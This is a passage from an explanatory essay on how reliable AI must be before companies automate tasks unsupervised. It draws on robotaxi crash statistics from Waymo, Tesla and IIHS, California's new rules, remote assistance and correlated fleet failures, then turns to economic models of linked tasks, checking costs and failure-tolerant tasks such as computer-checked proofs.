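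In April 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagements with other measures. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old reports counted precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing with a safety driver must now report a takeover only when the driver responds to a system failure, which is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving.

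California's new rules for autonomous vehicles expand crash reporting and require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Some requirements took effect at once and others are being phased in. Under the plan the department described in February, companies would report mileage and immobilised driverless cars for commercial service as well as testing. Outsiders could then calculate failure rates for the service passengers use, and for companies that have never published their mileage.

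The rules also require at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. These distances are too short to establish safety. At the crash rate of human drivers in the IIHS study, a car would complete 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash about 82% of the time. A car that crashed five times as often would still complete them without one 36% of the time. California therefore requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company operates it are safe.

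### Crashes per million miles

Crash rates are a more direct measure of safety, but robotaxi companies have reported a larger share of their crashes than human drivers have. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report around half of all crashes to the police. Comparing the raw rates would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

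Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to correct for this in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS release. They began with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't really crashes, along with two that had unusable descriptions, which left 736.

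The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled them. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 incidents, and counted both answers as reportable to avoid undercounting the robotaxis' incidents. Sixty-four of these involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

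Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. They compared it with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not then use them:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
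|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

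Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars only 40% less often. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. A robotaxi company can improve its own driving far more than that of the drivers behind its cars.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on judgements about short and sometimes heavily redacted descriptions. The comparison of roads is also rough. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo operated mostly in the city itself. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and no mileage data exist to adjust for this.

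Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It uses crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, because people are less likely to leave these unreported:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
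| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crashes were 84% below the human benchmark. That is enough data to be fairly confident that its cars have fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would.

The benchmark comes from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result, and the choice of benchmark greatly affects the absolute numbers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's analysis adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. With this benchmark, its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in the IIHS study. But across all cities, the two methods give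 similar reductions of 82% and 81%. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can check the calculation.

Many robotaxis travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

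Both comparisons use the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. That is the right standard for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis. A sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should expect a smaller benefit from the robotaxi, or perhaps none.

### The nines that driving needs

Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles for every ride they give, including the miles they travel empty. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers have a police-reported crash about once in 25,000 trips of that length, and Waymo's cars about once in 78,000. That is 4.4 nines of reliability for people and 4.9 for Waymo. A robotaxi that completed 99.99% of its rides without such a crash would still crash about two and a half times as often as human drivers.

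This is why the march of nines took so long for self-driving cars. The drive around Palo Alto that Karpathy remembered as perfect was evidence of perhaps one or two nines of reliability, and human drivers already had more than four. Once Waymo had passed the human rate, another half a nine prevented about two thirds of crashes.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths are so rare that even very large fleets take a long time to produce useful statistics. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how many miles would be enough. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers.

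If a fleet has no fatal crashes, the 3/*q* rule applies. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles, the distance the fleet must drive for 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. The fleet would have to cause about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to give an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years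 to drive the 11 billion.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before they put them on the market. This is still correct, but two of the numbers behind it have changed. The report calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars were already driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, enough to cover that distance in about 16 months. Waymo's injury record also suggests an improvement much larger than the 20% in the report's example. If the true death rate were half the human one, a fleet would need between one and two billion miles to have a good chance of proving that it was safer. At four million miles a week, that would take about five to ten years, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

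Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal crash involving any Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because human drivers in the same areas would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none over that distance about one time in three.

Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes because it says it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone. Its percentages imply about three crashes in the combined group, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. If none of the three crashes was fatal, that would be strong evidence that the cars kill fewer people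 than human drivers do, but if all three were, the result could easily be luck, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test rare situations without waiting for them to happen, but it can't include dangers that nobody thought to simulate, or errors that only robotaxis make.

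Public data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It is plausible but unproven that they also kill fewer. California allowed commercial driverless service years before anyone could show either statistically. If regulators had first required proof that the cars reduce deaths, nobody could have driven the miles needed to provide it.

### How the task was made easier

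Waymo reached this reliability while driving only in places it had prepared its cars for. In its early years of driverless service it stayed off motorways, and the cities in its published data get hardly any snow. This is a form of selective automation in which the company excludes hard cases in advance, so a car that operates only in Phoenix, for example, does not need to detect when a blizzard is beyond its ability.

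A car can still meet something it does not understand within its area. Its fallback is to stop safely, usually by pulling over, which engineers call reaching a *minimal risk condition*. This replaces a possible crash with a delay, which greatly reduces *L*, the loss from a failure. But stopping isn't always safe, and the car first has to recognise that it is in difficulty.

Remote staff then deal with many of the cases where the car would otherwise stay stuck. When it is unclear how a Waymo car should proceed, the car can send a question to a person, who views its surroundings and suggests what to do. Waymo says its remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the software can reject their advice. In February 2026 it had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half are in the Philippines, according to Axios'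 *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Remote staff cannot replace a safety driver in an emergency. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers more than three metres in a quarter of a second, and the person still has to understand the situation and reply. The car therefore has to react on its own when a child runs into the road. Remote staff can still help with decisions such as whether to go around a badly parked van, because the car can wait for an answer.

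### Whether remote help counts as supervision

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report argues that cars that need frequent help are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public can't judge this without the figures.

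Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes a ride, even if the staff are never idle. A safety driver would spend perhaps half an hour on the same 10-mile ride. The company has removed most of the labour, which makes the business worthwhile. But two minutes is still enough for staff to answer several short requests for help per ride, so the staffing figures don't show how often the cars need it.

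Waymo's cars are unsupervised by the definition used here, since nobody reviews their actions before they take effect. But remote staff help the cars, so the crash rates are for both together, and a company that bought the same software without the staff could not expect the same results. Most useful automation depends on people in this way. The supplier-payment system that passes doubtful invoices to a clerk handles the rest unsupervised, but its reliability still depends partly on the clerk.

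Remote help can cause errors as well as prevent them. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But according to the report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after requesting help from a remote worker and relying on the worker's incorrect information.

Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. The car is not driving itself during that time, so the miles they drive matter more than the number of questions they answer. Tesla has not disclosed either figure.

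### When many cars fail together

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so they may all make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Waymo recalled the software across its fleet, which meant installing an update. Shared software therefore also lets a company correct a mistake in every car much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers.

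Many self-driving cars can also get stuck at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that some cars sat in the road waiting for a reply, and Waymo paused the service. One remote worker for every 43 cars is enough only while cars need help at different times. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at once and each took a minute to answer, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

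Average reliability doesn't capture this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 3,000 cars has a one in 10,000 chance of getting stuck on a given day. If the cars fail independently, one gets stuck about every three days, and somebody moves it. If they all share one fault that appears on one day in 10,000, all 3,000 get stuck at once, about every 27 years on average. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, but the shared fault could trap ambulances across a city.

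*L* for one car's failure therefore depends on how many others fail at the same time. Crash statistics miss most of this harm because they don't count a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. California's requirement to report immobilised vehicles should make the problem more visible. Its new rules also let local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, which would reduce the number of cars that can fail together.

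New software creates another shared risk. Waymo pools crashes across all its software versions because each version alone has too few for reliable statistics. At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it can expect about three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, the change would probably be clear within a month or so. A doubling in the rate of serious injuries might take years to detect, because at that mileage they now happen only about once every five months. A long safe record is therefore weaker evidence about a new update than about earlier versions, and companies have to find most faults by testing each update before release.

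A single crash can also stop a whole fleet. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road that month and later closed its robotaxi programme. A company deciding whether its cars are ready has to include in *L* both the harm to the victim and the possible loss of its business. It therefore has a reason to demand that its cars be more reliable than the average human driver, at least if it expects its failures to become public.

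### Tesla's route

Waymo removed the driver in a small area and then expanded that area. Tesla started with supervised software that people can use over a much wider territory, and is removing the supervision later. Tesla's customers pay for the software and supervise it themselves, while Waymo pays safety drivers to do that work. Tesla's software is now available in nine European Union countries as well as North America, and more than three quarters of the cars it delivers in North America come with a subscription, as 苏 reports.

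This gives Tesla far more driving to learn from, but the crash record of supervised cars doesn't show how safe they would be unsupervised. A supervised car crashes only when the software makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 such errors, the same software would crash 100 times as often without them. Tesla could instead study driver interventions, but many of them are matters of caution or taste, which is also a problem with California's disengagement reports.

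Drivers do miss some errors. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla cars using driver assistance had 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Both figures include Autopilot, Tesla's older system, as well as Full Self-Driving. They don't show how often the software was to blame, or the crash rate, which would require the number of miles driven. But they show that having a driver present doesn't prevent every crash, even though the driver's own life depends on paying attention.

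Tesla also runs driverless robotaxis, on a much smaller scale than Waymo. In July 2026 it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covers every police-reported crash, human drivers would match that record about one time in five, since at the rate in the IIHS study they would average about 1.5 such crashes over that distance.

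By the end of September, the total had reached nearly two million miles. If Tesla publishes the necessary details, that is enough for a rough comparison of ordinary crashes, but not of deaths. Earlier that month, Tesla had begun using the Cybercab, a car it built for this purpose, in its Austin service.

Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after the launch. Only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. In the IIHS data, fewer than a quarter of the incidents at such low speeds were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. By that standard, perhaps one of the four driverless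 crashes would be worth reporting. Without separate mileage figures for the Cybercab, nobody outside Tesla can convert that count into a crash rate.

*Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027. That would be harder than running robotaxis, because owners expect to drive wherever they like. Tesla could limit unsupervised driving to certain areas, as Waymo does, but owners would then need to know exactly where the boundary was and take over there.

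Customers' cars would also need someone to help them when they get stuck. At Waymo's ratio of one remote worker to 43 vehicles, 1.74 million cars would need about 40,000 people on duty at once. The real number would be lower because private cars spend most of the day parked. A sober owner in the driver's seat could often help instead, but an owner who has to stay sober, awake and ready to drive gets only part of the benefit of a self-driving car.

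## Work made of linked tasks

A taxi company that installs self-driving equipment saves no wages until the software can do everything a driver was needed for. Many other jobs also consist of tasks that depend on one another. In such jobs, the break-even thresholds for single tasks are only a starting point, because the value of automating one task depends on how well people and machines do the others.

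### Kremer's O-ring model

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, an O-ring, had failed. Seven people died, although nearly every other part had worked. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal. In *O-ring production*, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. If a perfect product is worth *V*, then *n* tasks produce a value of

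*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Here *q* is the quality of a task, the share of the product's value that remains after the task is done. A quality of 99% could mean that a worker ruins one product in 100, or that every product loses 1% of its value.

If ten people each do one task at 99% quality, the result is worth 0.99^10, or about 90%, of a perfect product. If a machine with 90% quality replaces one of them, the result is worth only 82%. Its value drops by about 9%, although the average quality of the ten tasks falls by less than one percentage point. If a perfect product is worth $1,000, the machine costs the company $82 per product in lost quality, so it has to save more than that in wages.

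The same machine does less damage in a company where the other workers make more mistakes. If the other nine people work at 80% quality, a machine at 90% instead of 99% costs only $12 per product, because most of the value is already lost. A reliable machine is therefore worth more to a careful company than to a sloppy one. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concludes more generally that making one link in the chain more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

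The O-ring model, which multiplies together the quality of each task, fits some kinds of work better than others. A payment to the wrong account is worthless however carefully someone matched the invoice to the order, but a report with one poor chart is still mostly useful. People also notice and fix one another's mistakes, and an agent that corrects its own errors can finish a long run. The model is therefore most accurate where an error passes through the later tasks unnoticed.

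### What people do with the time they save

In Kremer's model, each worker has one task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

In this invented example, a company has one salaried specialist and one day to prepare a bid. The bid requires research, costing and writing. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the specialist spends on it, reaching 30% after a third of a day, 45% after half a day and 90% after a whole day. A perfect bid is worth $10,000. A machine can do any of the tasks at 80% quality for $2,000.

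| Tasks the machine does | Quality of the specialist's tasks | Value of the bid | Value minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $270 | $270 |
| One | 45% | $1,620 | −$380 |
| Two | 90% | $5,760 | $1,760 |
| All three | – | $5,120 | −$880 |

Automating two of the tasks together is very profitable, because the specialist can then spend the whole day on the third. A manager who considered one task at a time would still reject the machine, because automating any single task loses money.

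Adoption can therefore jump even if the machine improves smoothly. In this example, automating one task would not be profitable even if the machine were perfect, but automating two becomes profitable when the machine's quality reaches about 69%. The company buys nothing at 68%, then automates two thirds of the tasks at 69%, which makes its bids about 16 times as valuable.

The specialist may also earn more. One who was 10% better at everything would add $89 to a bid prepared by hand, but $576 once the machine did two of the tasks at 80% quality, so rival companies would have a reason to pay more for such a person. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which automation displaces labour from some tasks and raises the return to skill on the rest. But even if those who stay earn more, there could be fewer jobs if customers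 don't want more bids, and the gain in pay disappears if a machine takes over the last task too.

Gans and Goldfarb use this result to criticise common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the exposure of its tasks. If the tasks are linked, these measures overstate how many workers AI will displace. The newsletter *the work that remains* gives the example of a job in which machines can do nine of the ten tasks. If the tenth limits the quality of the whole, automating the other nine may not eliminate any of the job.

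Having more time for the remaining tasks helps only if people's work on them has room to improve. Suppose a person does ten linked tasks at 95% quality, and a machine takes over one at 90%. The overall result is just as good if the extra time raises the person's quality on the other nine to 95.6%. If the person was already working at 99%, the result will be worse even if the other nine become perfect. Linked work therefore needs a near-perfect machine mainly where people are already near-perfect.

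### Chains with one check at the end

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study another way tasks are linked, through the effort of checking each one. In their model, a job is an ordered series of steps. A person can do a step by hand or check the result after an AI does it. The AI can also do several steps in a row, called an "AI chain", and a person then checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again.

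If one attempt takes a person *t* minutes to request and check, and the steps succeed independently with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the expected time is

*t*/(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Adding a step to the chain lowers its chance of success but needs no extra check, so a company may automate a step that people do better. Suppose an employee writes a monthly report on supplier spending, and checking the AI's work takes 10 minutes at any stage. The AI can analyse the figures and write the report with a 90% chance of success, which takes the employee 11.1 minutes on average, including checks of repeated attempts. Fetching the figures by hand takes 8 minutes. The AI fetches them correctly 95% of the time, so checking that step alone would take 10.5 minutes on average, and the employee should keep it if it needs its own check. If the AI does the whole chain with one check at the end, the employee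 spends 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 19.1 when fetching the figures by hand.

But if the AI also analyses the figures and writes the report, the employee spends 19.1 minutes in total when fetching the figures by hand and 11.7 minutes when the AI does all three steps. The AI should then fetch the figures if it gets them right more than 58% of the time, even though handing over that step alone would not be worthwhile at any level of reliability.

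Automating a long chain of tasks can save time even when the chain usually fails. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time. Getting one success takes nearly three attempts on average, which means 29 minutes of checking at ten minutes per check. Checking each step would take 111 minutes. For ten equally reliable steps, checking only the completed chain saves time whenever each step succeeds more than about 77% of the time.

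These figures assume that the final check catches every error and that failures do no harm. If the AI fetched last year's data, the finished report might look fine. Suppose the employee catches only 80% of faulty reports, and the company can accept one faulty report in 100. Each of the ten steps then has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If one of the steps sends a payment, the company can't simply run the chain again after a failure.

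When tasks are chained, the order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two ten-step jobs in which half the steps are easy for an AI and half are so hard that it succeeds one time in ten. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand and each check takes 1, so doing the whole job by hand takes 50. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best split of work between the AI and a person takes 30. If the easy steps come first, one check covers all five and the total falls to 26. They suggest that AI may help more with preparing a lecture, where the suitable steps come together, than with tutoring, where they alternate with questions from a student.

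They also looked for these patterns in data on occupations, combining ratings of which tasks AI could do with records of what people use Claude for. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. In occupations where the suitable steps were scattered, people gave fewer of them to AI. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to give them to AI where it also did the neighbouring steps. These results fit their model, but the order of the steps in each occupation came from a GPT model. People may also use AI for neighbouring steps because the steps have other things in common, such as involving the same documents.

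### The rising cost of accuracy

Both models take the machine's quality as given. Li and colleagues instead ask how much quality a company should buy. Their estimates of the rising cost of accuracy in computer vision, discussed earlier, are based on image-recognition models that they trained under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty.

One way to convert accuracy into working time is to measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, and an AI narrows the list to five. The uncertainty, measured by the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities, falls from 6.2 to 1.6. On this measure, the AI has done 74% of the work. The company should keep paying for more accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. That point often comes before the AI can do the whole task.

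The full results show how quickly sharing the cost changes the answer:

| Who shares one system | Share of vision work (by pay) worth automating |
|---|---|
| One company | 10.8% (8.4% from partial automation, 2.4% from full) |
| One narrowly defined industry | 96.7% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% (3.8% from partial automation, 95.8% from full) |

"Full automation" here means matching the error rate that workers reported as typical for the task, so it doesn't always require near-perfect reliability. Partial automation can be nearly complete. When a narrowly defined industry shared a system and chose partial automation, the AI did 93% of the vision work on average.

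Recent progress weakens the cost assumption in two ways. First, the largest model in the experiments had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues note that very large models would fully automate tasks of reasonable difficulty. Second, many companies already use the same general-purpose models, so when a better one comes out, each company may get the extra accuracy for little more than the cost of switching.

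The cost of automation still rises as reliability nears perfection. Somebody has to pay for the training, and each company has to test the model on its own cases (ten times as many for each extra nine of reliability), connect it to its own records and deal with unusual inputs. Partial automation is therefore probably still the cheapest choice for many tasks with expensive errors, though more because of the costs of testing and failure than the cost of training.

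Partial automation may also save less labour than its success rate suggests. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that the cases an AI leaves to people may take longer than average. An AI that handles 90% of a company's supplier invoices saves only half of the clerk's time if the remaining 10% used to take up the other half.

### What thousands of workers' ratings show

How AI ability improves partly determines whether companies should expect useful automation to rise steadily or to jump after a long wait. Mertens and colleagues describe two patterns of improvement, "rising tides" and "crashing waves". In a rising tide, AI gets better at short and long tasks together. In a crashing wave, it goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and then does the same with longer ones.

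The first version of their study, from March 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings by workers experienced in the tasks. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the best models of mid-2024 produced work that was usable without edits about 50% of the time. By late 2025, the rate had risen to about 65%. If the trend continued, the success rate would be 80 to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

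Task length made little difference to success rates. In their July 2026 revision, which has more than 60,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues found that tasks ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. The corresponding curve in METR's data is about four times as steep. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed this gap, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain it. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the two sets of tasks differ in kind. METR's are mostly programming and research problems with definite answers, while theirs cover most occupations and often have many acceptable answers.

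The survey's design may also explain some of the difference. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. An agent that works for hours has to find that information, use software and avoid spoiling its earlier work, none of which the survey tested. Raters judged whether a manager would accept each answer but didn't put the answers to use, so they could have missed errors that would only appear later, and the survey can't show how often they did.

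A flat curve is encouraging for AI that assists people but discouraging for AI that works unsupervised. The best models of late 2025 did fairly well on tasks of several hours, but they reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Improving from fairly good to very reliable therefore takes a long time at every task length. The first version of the study projected that near-perfect success would take several years beyond 2029, and said this would give workers more time to adjust, particularly in tasks with little tolerance for error.

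The revised forecast of 88 to 97% by 2030 nearly agrees with the original, because one more year of the original trend would raise 80 to 95% to roughly 85 to 96%. This agreement doesn't test the forecast, since both versions cover models from the same period, mid-2024 to late 2025. In Epoch AI's tests of newer models, none met the standard for an employee on any task. Those tests don't show whether the forecast is right either, because they used a few demanding tasks and a much stricter standard than "minimally sufficient". Across all the models that Mertens and colleagues tested, the success rate was 60% for minimally sufficient work and 50% at the stricter standard of an average worker's quality.

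### Gradual improvement and sudden adoption

AI can improve gradually while a company's use of it changes suddenly, so the two patterns are compatible. The revised results imply that the odds of success grow by roughly half each year. Suppose a task has a 70% success rate in late 2025 and improves at that pace, and a job consists of ten such tasks that must all go right, independently of one another:

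| Late in | One task succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70% | 3% |
| 2027 | 84% | 17% |
| 2029 | 92% | 44% |
| 2031 | 96% | 69% |
| 2033 | 98% | 85% |
| 2035 | 99% | 93% |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since the pace may well change. At this pace, each additional nine of reliability takes nearly six years, compared with the two years that Ord calculated from METR's tests. Multiplying the steps' success rates delays the whole job's improvement and then makes it steeper, but the jump comes from the company's decision about when to stop supervising. If the company will let the AI do the whole job unsupervised only when at least nine jobs in ten succeed, it keeps its reviewer until about 2035 and then no longer needs one.

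Demirer and colleagues give an example in which the change comes much earlier. A job has a short step that needs an expensive expert and is hard for AI, followed by a long, easy step that a cheaper worker can do. They measure the AI's quality by its chance of success on a step of standard difficulty. As that chance rises from 25% to 77%, the AI helps only with the easy step, and the cost of the job falls slowly from 18 to about 12.5. Above 77%, the company no longer needs the expert. The cheaper worker has the AI do both steps and checks the result, and the cost falls to 2 as the AI approaches perfection.

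When the switch happens, the AI completes both steps correctly only about one time in six. A sudden reorganisation can therefore come well before near-perfect reliability, as soon as failures are easy to detect and retry, at least if the cheaper worker really can judge the expert's step. If nobody can judge that step, or if a failed attempt does harm, the AI has to become more reliable first.

Across a whole economy, such jumps may partly even out. Companies have different wages, losses from errors and ways of organising work, so they would switch in different years, and national statistics could show a smooth rise. But many of them rent the same few models, so if one new release takes a common task past the threshold for thousands of companies at once, they could all switch within a short time.

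Even then, a company may take years to reorganise the work around a task. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross found that call switching was tied to nearly every other part of the business, and that automation began only after the company and the technology had adapted to each other. A company that has built its ordering, record-keeping and customer service around a clerk may likewise be slow to use an AI that is already reliable enough, while a new competitor could use it from the start.

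## Unsupervised tasks that pay off despite frequent failure

In the last example from Demirer and colleagues, an AI that got a job right about one time in six was already worth using, because a worker could check each result and ask for another. If a machine does the checking, nobody has to look at the failures, and the AI can run unsupervised at much lower success rates. A *failure-tolerant task* is one that is worth automating without supervision even when most attempts fail.

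### The cost of one success

As before, *c* is the cost of running the AI once, *k* is the cost of a check, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. One success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so it costs

(*c* + *k*)/*p*.

If an AI succeeds 1% of the time, and each attempt costs $5 to run and check, a success costs $500 on average. Using the AI should still be worthwhile for someone who values the result at $10,000.

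An unlucky run of attempts can do worse than the average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds (pass@k with *k* = 300) is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. A budget of $1,500, which covers 300 attempts, therefore has a 5% chance of producing no successes.

Improving reliability that is already high adds very little for these tasks. Raising *p* from 1% to 2% halves the cost of a success, while raising it from 98% to 99% lowers the cost by only 1%. By contrast, for a system that pays suppliers unsupervised, going from 98% to 99% halves the number of wrong payments.

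The formula works only if failures are cheap, including the ones that the check catches. A payment to a forger is a loss even if software flags it a second later. If a success is worth *B* and each failed attempt does damage *F*, trying is worthwhile only when

*p* > (*c* + *k* + *F*)/(*B* + *F*).

With *B* at $10,000 and $5 for each attempt and check, the break-even reliability rises quickly as failures become more harmful:

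| Damage from each failed attempt | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| $100 | 1.04% |
| $1,000 | 9.1% |
| $10,000 | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | 99% |

The check also has to be trustworthy. If it wrongly accepts a share *f* of failed attempts, the share of accepted results that are genuine is

*p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When the AI succeeds on only 1% of attempts (*p* = 1%), a check that passes one failure in 100 leaves about half the accepted results wrong. For 99% of accepted results to be correct, the check can pass only about one failure in 10,000. The task therefore still requires about 99.99% reliability, but from the check rather than the AI.

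Finally, the attempts must not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI's whole approach is hopeless, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts now produce at least one success only about 50% of the time, and another 3,000 would hardly help. After 300 failures, the approach is almost certainly hopeless, so it makes sense to try a different one.

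### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well. A wrong proof harms nobody if it is discarded, and a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Checking was harder when AI wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that it was hard to establish without experts whether its answers to ten research-level problems were correct.

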